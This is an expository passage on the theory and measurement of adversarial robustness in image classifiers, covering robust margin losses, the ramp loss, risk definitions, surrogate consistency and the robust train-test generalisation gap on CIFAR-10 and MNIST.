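Croce and Hein give both figures for a 2020 MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues, who trained it to be easy to certify. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. Its robust test error is therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%, a range of 64 images in a test set of 10,000. It was also the most attack-resistant MNIST network in their comparison. For Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at the same budget, the attacks above show that robust accuracy is at most 88.21%, but they cannot give a lower bound.

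## The robust expected loss and the robust empirical loss

The robust margin describes a classifier at one example. To describe it over many, we count how often the robust margin is at or below a threshold $\gamma\ge0$. The robust expected loss is the probability of this for a fresh example from the data distribution, and the robust empirical loss is the share of the $m$ training examples for which it happens:

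$$R_\gamma(f_w)=\Pr\big(RM(f_w(x),y)\le\gamma\big),\qquad \hat R_\gamma(f_w)=\frac1m\,\#\{i: RM(f_w(x_i),y_i)\le\gamma\}$$

Sun and Lin write these losses in this form, which replaces the clean margin in $L_\gamma$ and $\hat L_\gamma$ with the robust margin. Xiao and colleagues instead count an example if some $x'$ in the ball has a margin of at most $\gamma$. The two versions agree whenever some input in the attack set attains the smallest margin, which happens with continuous scores and a closed ball. At $\gamma=0$ the expected loss $R_0$ is the robust error, and $1-R_0$ is the robust accuracy, which attacks bound from above and certificates bound from below.

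Suppose five training examples have robust margins 2.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. Only the last is at or below zero, so $\hat R_0=0.2$. Three are at or below 0.5, so $\hat R_{0.5}=0.6$. The classifier labels the examples with margins 0.4 and 0.1 correctly under every permitted attack, but they count as errors at $\gamma=0.5$ because their margins are below 0.5. The empirical loss is a step function of $\gamma$ that rises by one fifth at each of the five margins.

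### How the losses are ordered

If the attack set contains the clean input, the robust margin is at most the clean margin. Every example with $M\le\gamma$ then also has $RM\le\gamma$, which gives $L_\gamma\le R_\gamma$. An example with $RM\le0$ also has $RM\le\gamma$ for any $\gamma\ge0$, so $R_0\le R_\gamma$. Putting these together,

$$L_0\ \le\ R_0\ \le\ R_\gamma$$

Enlarging the attack set can lower an example's robust margin but never raise it. So if $A(x)\subseteq A'(x)$ for every $x$, each example that counts as an error under $A$ also counts as one under $A'$, and the expected loss under $A'$ is at least as large as under $A$. The same arguments apply to the empirical losses, with shares of the sample instead of probabilities.

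The difference $R_0-L_0$ is the probability that the classifier gets the clean input right but some permitted change makes it wrong. AutoAttack reduced the test accuracy of the network by Atzmon and colleagues from 81.30% to 40.22%, so the difference on those test images is at least 41 percentage points.

The first inequality can fail when the attack set leaves out the clean input. For example, a network that Robey and colleagues trained on one-step attacks made fewer errors on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

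### The ramp loss

A count of errors is awkward in proofs because it jumps. If an example has a robust margin of 0.001, a tiny change in the weights can turn it from correct to incorrect. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope:

$$\varphi_\gamma(t)=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\,1-t/\gamma)\big)$$

It is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of $\gamma$ or more, and falls in a straight line between them. For the five examples at $\gamma=0.5$, the ramp losses are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.4. This lies between $\hat R_0=0.2$ and $\hat R_{0.5}=0.6$, as it must. An example with $RM\le0$ has a ramp loss of exactly 1, and an example with a ramp loss above zero has $RM<\gamma$. Averaging over the distribution or over the sample therefore gives

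$$R_0\le\mathbb E\big[\varphi_\gamma(RM)\big]\le R_\gamma,\qquad \hat R_0\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi_\gamma(RM_i)\le\hat R_\gamma$$

where $RM_i$ is the robust margin of training example $i$.

The ramp is never steeper than $1/\gamma$, so if a change in the weights moves every robust margin by at most $a$, the average ramp loss moves by at most $a/\gamma$. Suppose all five margins fall by 0.15. The fourth drops from 0.1 to −0.05, so $\hat R_0$ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The average ramp loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5, an increase of 0.1, which is below the limit of $a/\gamma = 0.3$.

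A typical proof uses both sandwiches. It bounds $R_0$ by the expected ramp loss, shows that the expected ramp loss exceeds its sample average by at most some amount $c$, and bounds the sample average by $\hat R_\gamma$. This gives $R_0\le\hat R_\gamma+c$, where the threshold $\gamma$ applies only to the training loss. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) first proves a bound for any loss that takes values between 0 and 1 and changes at a rate of at most $\rho$ as the scores change. Replacing $\rho$ with $1/\gamma$ gives a margin bound. A difference of two scores can change faster than either score, but this affects only a constant factor, which the paper's notation omits.

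The bound on $c$ grows with the slope of the ramp, so choosing $\gamma$ involves the same trade-off as for the clean margin loss.

### Maximising the loss and minimising the margin

Some papers define robustness by the largest loss over the attack set and others by the smallest margin. For a loss that depends only on the margin, the two definitions agree. Let $\psi$ be a continuous function that never increases. Then, whenever the robust margin is finite,

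$$\sup_{x'\in A(x)}\psi\big(M(f_w(x'),y)\big)=\psi\big(RM(f_w(x),y)\big)$$

where the supremum, written sup, is the least upper bound.

1. Every $x'$ in $A(x)$ has a margin of at least $RM$. Since $\psi$ never increases, its value at $x'$ is at most $\psi(RM)$, so the left side is at most the right side.
2. By the definition of the infimum, the attack set contains inputs $x'_1,x'_2,\dots$ whose margins approach $RM$. Since $\psi$ is continuous, their losses approach $\psi(RM)$, so the left side is at least the right side.

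The proof doesn't assume that a worst input exists. If one exists, step 2 can use it directly, and the identity then holds for any function that never increases, including the error count. Taking expectations of both sides shows that the expected worst-case ramp loss is $\mathbb E[\varphi_\gamma(RM)]$. The identity doesn't cover cross-entropy with three or more classes.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the two-class case. Their classifier has a single score $\langle w,x\rangle$ and labels $y=\pm1$, so the margin is $y\langle w,x\rangle$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $c$, the worst-case logistic loss is

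$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le c}\log\big(1+e^{-y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle}\big)=\log\big(1+e^{-(y\langle w,x\rangle-c\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

For $x=(0.5,\,0.25)$, $y=1$, $w=(1,1)$ and $c=0.25$, the clean margin is 0.75 and the robust margin is $0.75-0.25\times2=0.25$. The loss rises from 0.387 on the clean input to 0.576 at the worst one. We can compute this worst-case loss from the robust margin without searching for the input.

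In this linear setting, training on the worst-case loss also ends up maximising the margin. Feng and Paudice assume that some linear classifier has a positive robust margin on every training example. They prove that gradient descent with any constant step size then turns $w$ towards the direction that maximises the smallest robust margin, measured with weights of length 1. One data set in their paper consists of the example above and a second example, $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with the same label. The direction $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ maximises the smallest clean margin on this data, but its smallest robust margin is only about 0.224. The best direction under attack is $(1,0)$, which has a smallest robust margin of 0.25. Convergence is very slow, with a remaining error in the direction of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps.

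### Estimating the expected loss from a sample

Suppose somebody fixes the weights $w$ before drawing the examples. Each example then has probability $R_\gamma$ of counting as an error, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat R_\gamma(f_w)\big]=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Pr\big(RM(f_w(x_i),y_i)\le\gamma\big)=R_\gamma(f_w)$$

and the empirical loss is an unbiased estimate. If the examples are also independent, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{R_\gamma(1-R_\gamma)/m}$. With 10,000 examples and a robust error of 45%, that is about half a percentage point. The calculation requires exact robust margins. An attack that misses some errors gives an estimate that is too low on average, and more examples don't correct it.

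The argument fails for a model trained on the same examples, because the weights then depend on the sample. Let $\hat w$ be weights that make $\hat R_\gamma$ as small as possible. On average over samples,

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat R_\gamma(f_{\hat w})\big]=\mathbb E\big[\min_w\hat R_\gamma(f_w)\big]\ \le\ \min_w\mathbb E\big[\hat R_\gamma(f_w)\big]=\min_wR_\gamma(f_w)\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[R_\gamma(f_{\hat w})\big]$$

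The first inequality holds because choosing the best weights separately for each sample does at least as well as choosing one set of weights for all samples. So the training loss of the best-fitting model is, on average, no higher than its true loss. The result doesn't apply exactly to real training, which only approximately minimises a surrogate. But real training lowers the training loss in the same way.

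The effect can be large. If each of 100 classifiers fails under attack on half of all examples, independently of the others, then each has a 1 in 32 chance of withstanding every attack on a sample of five training examples. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 96%. Selecting that classifier gives $\hat R_0=0$, although $R_0=0.5$. Test error has a milder version of the same bias if the developer uses the test set to choose among saved versions of a network.

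### The label of a perturbed input

The robust margin uses the original input's label for every altered version of that input. Attias and colleagues also score the learner against the original label. In their model, a corrupted input from a different space may have no true label of its own.

When altered inputs have their own true labels, a researcher could use those instead of the original labels. The two conventions can give different results only if a permitted change crosses the boundary between the true classes. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, list several names for each. Definitions that keep the original label include "corrupted-instance" and "constant-in-the-ball" risk. "Error-region" and "exact-in-the-ball" risk use the true label at the new point. "Prediction-change" risk uses no true labels and depends only on whether the adversary can change the classifier's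 output.

To compare them, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true class be 1 when $x\ge0.5$ and 0 otherwise, and let the adversary move $x$ by at most 0.1. The table gives the probability of an error for three classifiers.

| Classifier | No attack | Original label | True label at the new point | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 when $x\ge0.5$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Class 1 when $x\ge0.6$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
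| Always class 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first classifier is perfect, but its robust error under the original-label convention is 0.2 because the adversary can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary. The second classifier has the same robust error, although it makes real mistakes. The classifier that ignores its input scores best when robustness is measured by prediction change.

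No classifier can have a robust error below 0.2 in this example. An input of 0.35 belongs to class 0 and one of 0.55 to class 1, but the adversary can move both to 0.45, where any classifier gives them the same prediction and gets one wrong. Each input between 0.3 and 0.5 can likewise be paired with the one 0.2 above it. These pairs cover 40% of the distribution, and the classifier gets at least one input in each pair wrong. Pydi and Jog give the general formula for two equally likely classes. The lowest possible robust error is $\frac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$, where $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of one class's distribution that has to move by more than $2\varepsilon$ to turn it into the other's. In this example $D_{0.1}=0.6$, which again gives 0.2. An error of zero is possible only if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

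Keeping the original label for a perturbed input is the natural choice for images at a budget of 8/255, since hardly any permitted change should alter the true class. This choice is doubtful for graphs that can be freely rewired, since the rewiring may alter the true class.

### Whether the expected loss exists

$R_\gamma$ is a probability, so the set of examples with $RM\le\gamma$ must be measurable, meaning that the data distribution assigns it a probability. For some classifiers this can fail, because the infimum runs over uncountably many altered inputs. Pydi and Jog describe a two-class classifier by its decision region $A$, the set of inputs it assigns to class 1. An input from class 0 is an error under attack if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point in $A$, so the robust error depends on the probability of the set of all such inputs, called the expansion of $A$.

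Probability theory usually works with Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a Borel set whose $\varepsilon$-expansion is not Borel, so a classifier can have an undefined robust error even if its decision regions are Borel.

One solution is to assign probabilities to more sets. Expansions of Borel sets belong to a larger collection, the universal completion, to which every probability distribution extends uniquely. In Euclidean space, expanding any Lebesgue-measurable set (roughly, any set with a well-defined volume) gives another Lebesgue-measurable set.

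Other papers had avoided the problem by using the closed expansion, which contains every point whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This set is always measurable, but it can include points slightly beyond the adversary's budget. If $A$ is the open interval from 0 to 1, the point $-\varepsilon$ is in the closed expansion, although every point of $A$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from it. When both classes have probability densities, such boundary points have probability zero and the two definitions give the same error.

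Networks with continuous scores don't have this problem under norm-ball attacks. Suppose the robust margin at $x$ is below $\gamma$. Then some permitted change $\delta$ makes the margin at $x+\delta$ smaller than $\gamma$, and by continuity the same $\delta$ does this for all inputs close enough to $x$. The inputs with $RM<\gamma$ therefore form an open set, which is measurable. The set with $RM\le\gamma$ is the intersection of the sets with $RM<\gamma+1/n$ for $n=1,2,\dots$, so it is also measurable.

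The difficulty remains in theorems about all possible classifiers, such as the formula for the lowest robust error. Pydi and Jog say that neglecting these details has led to incorrect proofs. They also use the careful definition to show that the robust error, where the adversary attacks each input separately, equals the ordinary error on the worst distribution the adversary could create by moving each input at most $\varepsilon$.

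### Worst case or average

A single bad perturbation makes an example count towards $R_0$, however rare such perturbations are in the ball. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, replace the worst perturbation with random ones. They study weighted majority votes of two-class classifiers, for which finding the worst perturbation is intractable. Their averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the vote is wrong after one random perturbation, drawn from a distribution that may depend on the example. Their averaged-max risk is the probability that the vote is wrong after at least one of $n$ such perturbations.

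If 1% of the perturbations of some example cause an error, it contributes 0.01 to the averaged risk. With 100 draws it contributes $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$ to the averaged-max risk, and it contributes 1 to the robust error. For every distribution of perturbations within the ball,

$$\text{averaged risk}\ \le\ \text{averaged-max risk}\ \le\ R_0$$

and the middle term never falls as $n$ grows. This follows from the ordering by attack set, since the averaged-max risk is a robust error over a random finite set that gets larger with each draw. It need not approach $R_0$, because the bad perturbations may have probability zero.

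Viallard and colleagues also prove that $R_0$ exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between randomly perturbed examples and worst-case ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The bound is useful only when random perturbations resemble attacks, and in high dimensions they often don't. For the linear CIFAR-10 classifier whose weight differences all have absolute value $c$, a random perturbation typically moves the lead by about $1.7c$, while the worst one lowers it by about $96c$. If the true class leads by $10c$, fewer than one random perturbation in a million causes an error, but the worst one does, so $R_0$ counts the example as an error.

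An average over perturbations can be estimated without bias from random draws, with no search. It suits noise from a faulty sensor better than it suits an adversary who chooses the perturbation.

### Surrogate losses and the robust error

Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss in the hope of also minimising the robust error. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) determines which losses achieve this for every two-class data distribution, given exact attacks, the full distribution and no restriction on the classifier. A loss $\varphi$ of the margin does so if and only if some number $a$ satisfies $\frac12(\varphi(a)+\varphi(-a))<\varphi(0)$. The ramp loss meets this condition, because $a=\gamma$ gives ½ on the left and 1 on the right, but no convex loss does, including two-class cross-entropy. In the interval example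 above, suppose a classifier's score has the wrong sign and size $1/n$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the right sign and size $n$ elsewhere. As $n$ grows, its worst-case cross-entropy approaches the lowest possible value, but its robust error stays at 0.4, twice the minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes such failures as fairly atypical. If the data have a density, a convex loss succeeds exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique, and the paper bounds how fast the robust error then converges. In the interval example it isn't unique, since every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 is optimal. For two normal distributions on a line with equal variances, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that this classifier is unique only when $\varepsilon$ is less than half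 the distance between the means, and leaves the general question open. For more than two classes and restricted families of classifiers, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) introduces smooth surrogates designed for the adversarial setting and proves bounds that link them to the robust error.

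## What the gap between robust training and test error measures

Training chooses the weights to suit the training examples, so a classifier usually withstands attacks better on those examples than on new ones. Researchers express the difference in two ways. The train-test gap compares two robust error rates:

$$R_0(f_w)-\hat R_0(f_w)$$

The margin-form gap also requires each training example to clear a threshold $\gamma$:

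$$R_0(f_w)-\hat R_\gamma(f_w)$$

The term "robust generalisation gap" has two meanings. Liang and colleagues use it for the margin form, which Sun and Lin call the robust generalisation error. *Does Order Matter* uses it for the expected loss minus the training loss, with no threshold. Luo and colleagues (2026) also use it for a train-test difference in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, where they subtract robust test accuracy from robust training accuracy, both measured under a named attack.

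### How the two gaps are related

Adding and subtracting $\hat R_\gamma$ gives

$$R_0-\hat R_0=\big(R_0-\hat R_\gamma\big)+\big(\hat R_\gamma-\hat R_0\big)$$

The last bracket is the share of training examples whose robust margin is above zero but no greater than $\gamma$. The classifier gets these examples right under every permitted attack, but only narrowly. This share cannot be negative, so the margin-form gap is never larger than the train-test gap.

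In a hypothetical example with $R_0=0.53$, $\hat R_0=0.10$ and $\hat R_\gamma=0.35$, the train-test gap is 0.43 and the margin-form gap is 0.18. They differ by 0.25 because a quarter of the training examples have robust margins between zero and $\gamma$.

If we raise the threshold until $\hat R_\gamma=0.70$, the margin-form gap falls to −0.17, although the same classifier still fails on 53% of new examples. Once $\gamma$ exceeds every robust margin in the training set, $\hat R_\gamma=1$ and the gap is $R_0-1$, which cannot be positive for any classifier. A small or negative margin-form gap is therefore no evidence of robustness. Since $R_0$ is the sum of the gap and $\hat R_\gamma$, we need both to be low at the same threshold to conclude that $R_0$ is low.

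A small train-test gap doesn't show robustness either. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust error of 0.9 on both the training set and new data, so its gap is zero. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) describes a training method that repeatedly erases some of the weights in the later layers. The method reduced the gap from 47.56 points to about 12.54, while robust training accuracy fell from 92% to 69%. If those figures describe the same networks, robust test accuracy rose from about 44% to 56%, which accounts for 12 of the 35 points by which the gap shrank. The other 23 came from the drop in training accuracy.

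Some papers measure the gap in a surrogate loss instead of an error rate. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, take the largest loss over the norm ball for each example and subtract the training average from the expected value. This gap can change even when no prediction does. Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of new examples with a worst-case cross-entropy of 2, and further training raises their loss to 6 while all other losses stay the same. The loss gap grows by 0.04, but the error gap doesn't change. A loss gap of 0.4 also can't be read as 40 percentage points, because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

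### What the train-test gap measures

The train-test gap measures how far robustness on the training examples overstates robustness on new examples from the same distribution, for one attack set. In the figures above, the classifier gets 90% of training examples right under attack, but would get only 47% of new examples right.

The gap is defined for a particular attack set. A larger budget never lowers training or test error, but it can widen or narrow the gap between them. At a budget of zero, the gap is the ordinary generalisation gap. At a budget large enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, a classifier that must choose one of ten equally common classes fails on at least 90% of both sets, so the gap is at most 0.1. The large gaps occur between these extremes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares adversarial training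 on CIFAR-10 at four $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. Robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack declines late in training, was more severe at the larger budgets.

Measuring a gap does not show what caused it. One possible cause is that the model has fitted noise in the training labels. For regression, *Does Order Matter* proves that any sufficiently smooth model that fits this noise must have a gap. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the lowest expected squared error any model can reach. Let $e$ be the model's mean squared error on the clean training examples, and let $L$ be an upper bound on how fast its output changes with the input.

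1. A perturbation of length at most $\rho$ moves the output by at most $L\rho$. The robust training loss is therefore at most $(\sqrt e+L\rho)^2$.
2. The expected loss under attack is at least the expected loss on clean inputs, which is at least $\sigma^2$.
3. Subtracting gives a gap of at least $\sigma^2-(\sqrt e+L\rho)^2$.

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $e=0.01$ and $L\rho=0.1$, the gap is at least $0.25-0.04=0.21$. If the model is steeper and $L\rho$ reaches 0.4, the lower bound drops to zero and it no longer guarantees a gap.

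*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) interprets the gap more strongly, as a measure of how much a network relies on features with no causal connection to the label. The definition doesn't support this. Suppose that cows stand on grass in nearly all the training and test photographs. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass relies heavily on a spurious feature, but the feature works equally well on both sets and so adds nothing to the gap. Only patterns that hold in the training sample but fail on new draws, such as memorised label noise, can add to it.

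### Four other differences

Several other comparisons give numbers that resemble the train-test gap. In the table, $R_0^{\text{adv}}$ is the error measured with a particular attack, $A$ and $B$ are two attacks, and $D$ and $D'$ are two data distributions.

| Difference | Formula | What changes between the two terms |
|---|---|---|
| Train-test gap | $R_0-\hat R_0$ | the examples |
| Clean minus robust accuracy | $R_0-L_0$ | whether there is an attack |
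| Missed error | $R_0-R_0^{\text{adv}}$ | how thoroughly the attack searches |
| Change of attack | $R_0^B-\hat R_0^A$ | the examples and the attack |
| Change of distribution | $R_0(D')-R_0(D)$ | where new examples come from |

#### Clean minus robust accuracy

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its training method reaches 79.81% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 42.43% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The attack lowers accuracy on the same set of images by 37 points. This drop doesn't involve the training set, so the gap between training and test error under attack could be large or zero. That gap can be large because attacks cause few errors on the training images and many on new ones.

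#### Missed error

The same method scores 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD, so PGD missed almost 9 points of error that AutoAttack found. AutoAttack may have missed some too. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the difference between the true and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the adversary, which when high makes a model look more robust than it is.

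An exact search wouldn't remove every source of error. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that the norm ball is usually only part of the set of altered inputs that should count. Its example is a two-class classifier that makes no errors inside the ball but has a risk of 1 over the larger set. The train-test gap over the ball doesn't measure this difference between the two attack sets.

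#### Change of attack

One ResNet-50 in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), trained on the one-step FGSM attack (the sign version of FGM), had an accuracy of 97.1% under FGSM and 1.5% under PGD. Anybody who took the training figure from one attack and the test figure from the other would find a "gap" of more than 90 points. We can split such a figure into two parts:

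$$R_0^B-\hat R_0^A=\big(R_0^B-\hat R_0^B\big)+\big(\hat R_0^B-\hat R_0^A\big)$$

Only the first bracket is a train-test gap, and in cases like this one, nearly all of the total is in the second. *Fast is better than free* (2020) found that when FGSM training fails, accuracy on the training data under PGD suddenly drops to 0%. The robust training error is then 1, so the train-test gap under PGD cannot be positive.

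This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which it began around the thirteenth pass through the data. Accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images, while test accuracy under PGD collapsed. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) distinguish this failure from robust overfitting. A stronger attack on the training set exposes catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting occurs under the attack used in training and can be detected only on held-out examples.

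#### Change of distribution

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. The clean accuracy of existing networks was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new images. One wide residual network dropped from 95.9% to 89.7%.

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between the old and new test errors into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from years of tuning on the old test set, and the distribution gap comes from slightly harder new images. The third part, which they call the generalisation gap, is only the random sampling error of the new test set. The networks had never seen that set, so this part doesn't depend on how well they fit their training data. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the more accurate ones lost less accuracy,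 so they attribute most of the drop to the distribution gap. Their figures are for clean images, but robust error could rise for the same reason. The difference between robust training error and robust error on the new test set would then combine the train-test gap with the effect of harder images.

### How missed errors bias the measured gap

A real measurement uses an imperfect attack on both sets, so each of the two errors can be too low. Write the missed errors as

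$$u=R_0-R_0^{\text{adv}},\qquad \hat u=\hat R_0-\hat R_0^{\text{adv}}$$

where $u$ is for new data and $\hat u$ is for the training set. Neither can be negative if the attack stays inside the attack set. Substituting these into the measured gap gives

$$R_0^{\text{adv}}-\hat R_0^{\text{adv}}=\big(R_0-\hat R_0\big)-u+\hat u$$

The measured gap is the true gap, minus the missed error on new data, plus the missed error on the training data.

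Suppose the true robust error is 0.15 on the training set and 0.53 on new data, but the attack finds only 0.10 and 0.45. The true gap is $0.53-0.15=0.38$, and the measured gap is $0.45-0.10=0.35$. The attack underestimates the two errors by 0.05 and 0.08 but the gap by only 0.03, because the subtraction cancels most of the bias.

The measured gap can also be too large. If the attack finds errors of 0.07 on the training set and 0.50 on new data for the same classifier, it misses 0.08 and 0.03 respectively, and the measured gap is 0.43 instead of 0.38. The measured gap is too large when the attack misses more error on the training set and too small when it misses more on new data. New data usually has more errors to miss. If the attack misses the same fraction $q$ of the errors in each set, the measured gap is $(1-q)$ times the true gap, so it is too small whenever the true gap is positive.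 To overstate the gap in our example, the attack would have to miss training errors at more than about 3.5 times the rate at which it misses errors on new data (0.53/0.15).

Adversarial training could produce such a pattern. It adjusts the weights until one particular attack fails on the training examples, which can happen either because the attack has no errors left to find or because it no longer finds the ones that remain. Missed errors may be more common on training examples than on new ones. Evaluating with a different attack from the one used in training reduces this risk.

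Xiao and colleagues say that in practice the gap over the whole ball is much larger than the gap under FGSM. By the identity above, FGSM therefore misses more error on new data than on the training data. This does not always hold. In catastrophic overfitting, the stronger attack finds errors on nearly every example in both sets, so the gap under that attack almost disappears.

We can bound the true gap without knowing $u$ and $\hat u$ if attacks and certificates give lower and upper bounds on each robust error. Suppose these bounds show that the training error is between 0.10 and 0.25 and the error on new data is between 0.45 and 0.60. The true gap is then at least $0.45-0.25=0.20$ and at most $0.60-0.10=0.50$. The widths of the two ranges add, so if both are fairly wide, we learn little about the gap.

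### Estimating the gap in practice

#### The same attack on both sets

The simplest way to measure the gap is to freeze the weights and run the same attack on the training and test sets, with the same budget, steps, restarts and objective. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so attacking a random sample of 10,000 training images saves most of the computation and adds little uncertainty.

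Luo and colleagues measure the gap with ten-step PGD on both the training and test sets, and report AutoAttack results separately. For the full version of their method, they report a gap of 2.86 points under PGD and a test accuracy of 54.56% under AutoAttack. Because these figures come from different attacks, adding them does not give the training accuracy under either one. They also use ten-step PGD to train the network, so the measured training error may omit errors that this attack fails to find because the network was trained against it.

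#### Augmentation

Networks rarely train on the original images, because adversarial training commonly crops each image at random and flips some of them horizontally, according to *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). $\hat R_0$ is defined on the original images, so we have to switch these changes off before measuring it. The error that a developer logs during training is for the altered copies, which are often harder. If the training error is 0.16 on the copies and 0.10 on the originals, and the test error is 0.53, using the logged error gives a gap of 0.37 instead of 0.43.

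The training error in the log is also an average over weights that were still changing. Recomputing it on the original images, with the weights used for the test, solves both problems.

#### Sampling error

At $R_0=0.53$, the test error has a standard error of half a percentage point on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. For 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of at most one point either way.

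The training error has no sampling error if we attack the whole training set, because $\hat R_0$ is defined as the share of those examples that fail. If we attack only 10,000 of the 50,000 examples and the error is 0.10, its standard error is about 0.3 points. The standard error of the gap then rises from 0.50 to about 0.57 points.

Small differences between reported gaps therefore need careful interpretation. When Luo and colleagues replaced a per-image setting with one value per class, the gap rose from 2.86 to 3.22 points. This 0.36-point increase is smaller than the standard error of either test figure. A comparison on the same images can be more precise than the separate standard errors suggest, but it still does not account for variation between training runs.

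Robust error can also change from one pass through the data to the next, so Rice and colleagues average the final test error over the last five passes. For $\ell_\infty$ training, the standard deviation across those passes was 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.87 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A gap measured at a single final checkpoint on ImageNet would therefore be very unreliable.

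#### Final and selected checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The final checkpoint and the one with the lowest robust test error can have very different gaps because of robust overfitting. Each gap is valid for its own network, but comparing methods can mislead if one is measured at its final checkpoint and the other at its checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

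Selecting the checkpoint on the test set makes the test error, and so the gap, look too small. If ten checkpoints had the same true error and independent sampling errors of half a point, the lowest of the ten measured errors would be about 0.8 points too low on average. The real bias should be smaller, because all the checkpoints are tested on the same images and their sampling errors are strongly correlated.

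To avoid the bias from choosing a checkpoint on the test set, Rice and colleagues kept 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images out of training and used them to choose the checkpoint instead. The chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error. This difference is well within sampling error, so selection on the test set did little harm in that experiment. A developer who tries many methods and settings on the same test images has far more chances to get a low error by luck. Separate validation images avoid this and take little data away from training. They must also be left out of the training error, because the network never trained on them.

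## How large the gap is in trained networks

If adversarial training on CIFAR-10 runs to the end with no measures against overfitting, the resulting network can withstand almost every attack on its training images but fail under attack on half of the test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. Ordinary training on the same images leaves a gap of around 10 points.

### Early measurements

Xiao and colleagues credit the 50-point figure to Mądry and colleagues, whose main text gives test accuracies but no training accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8 pixel levels. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step sign attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. The gap cannot be calculated from these figures, because a test accuracy of 45.8%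 is compatible with any gap from zero to 54.2 points, depending on the training accuracy under the same attack.

The training figure comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper's wide residual network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set fully, even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points less than on attacked training images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack.

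The same procedure on MNIST gave around 90% accuracy under attack and a fairly small gap. Most pixels in an MNIST image are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can remove small perturbations by rounding them. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.05 can rise to at most 0.35 under a budget of 0.3, which still rounds to black. Schmidt and colleagues report that adding a rounding layer gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at a budget of 0.1, with no other change to the network or the training algorithm. Results on MNIST are therefore a poor guide to results on colour photographs.

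Xiao and colleagues later compared ordinary and adversarial training of VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, on three data sets. CIFAR-100 has small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust gap divided by standard gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

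The two gaps in each column come from networks with different weights, so their difference combines the effects of the attack and of adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues do not state which attack or budget they used for the table, or whether the training term includes a margin threshold. If it does, the train-test gaps are at least as large as the figures shown.

The robust gap on CIFAR-100 is 78.82 points, close to the maximum possible gap of 100. Robust accuracy must therefore be at least 78.82% on the training set and at most 21.18% on the test set. The ratio in the last row falls on harder data sets partly because of this 100-point maximum.

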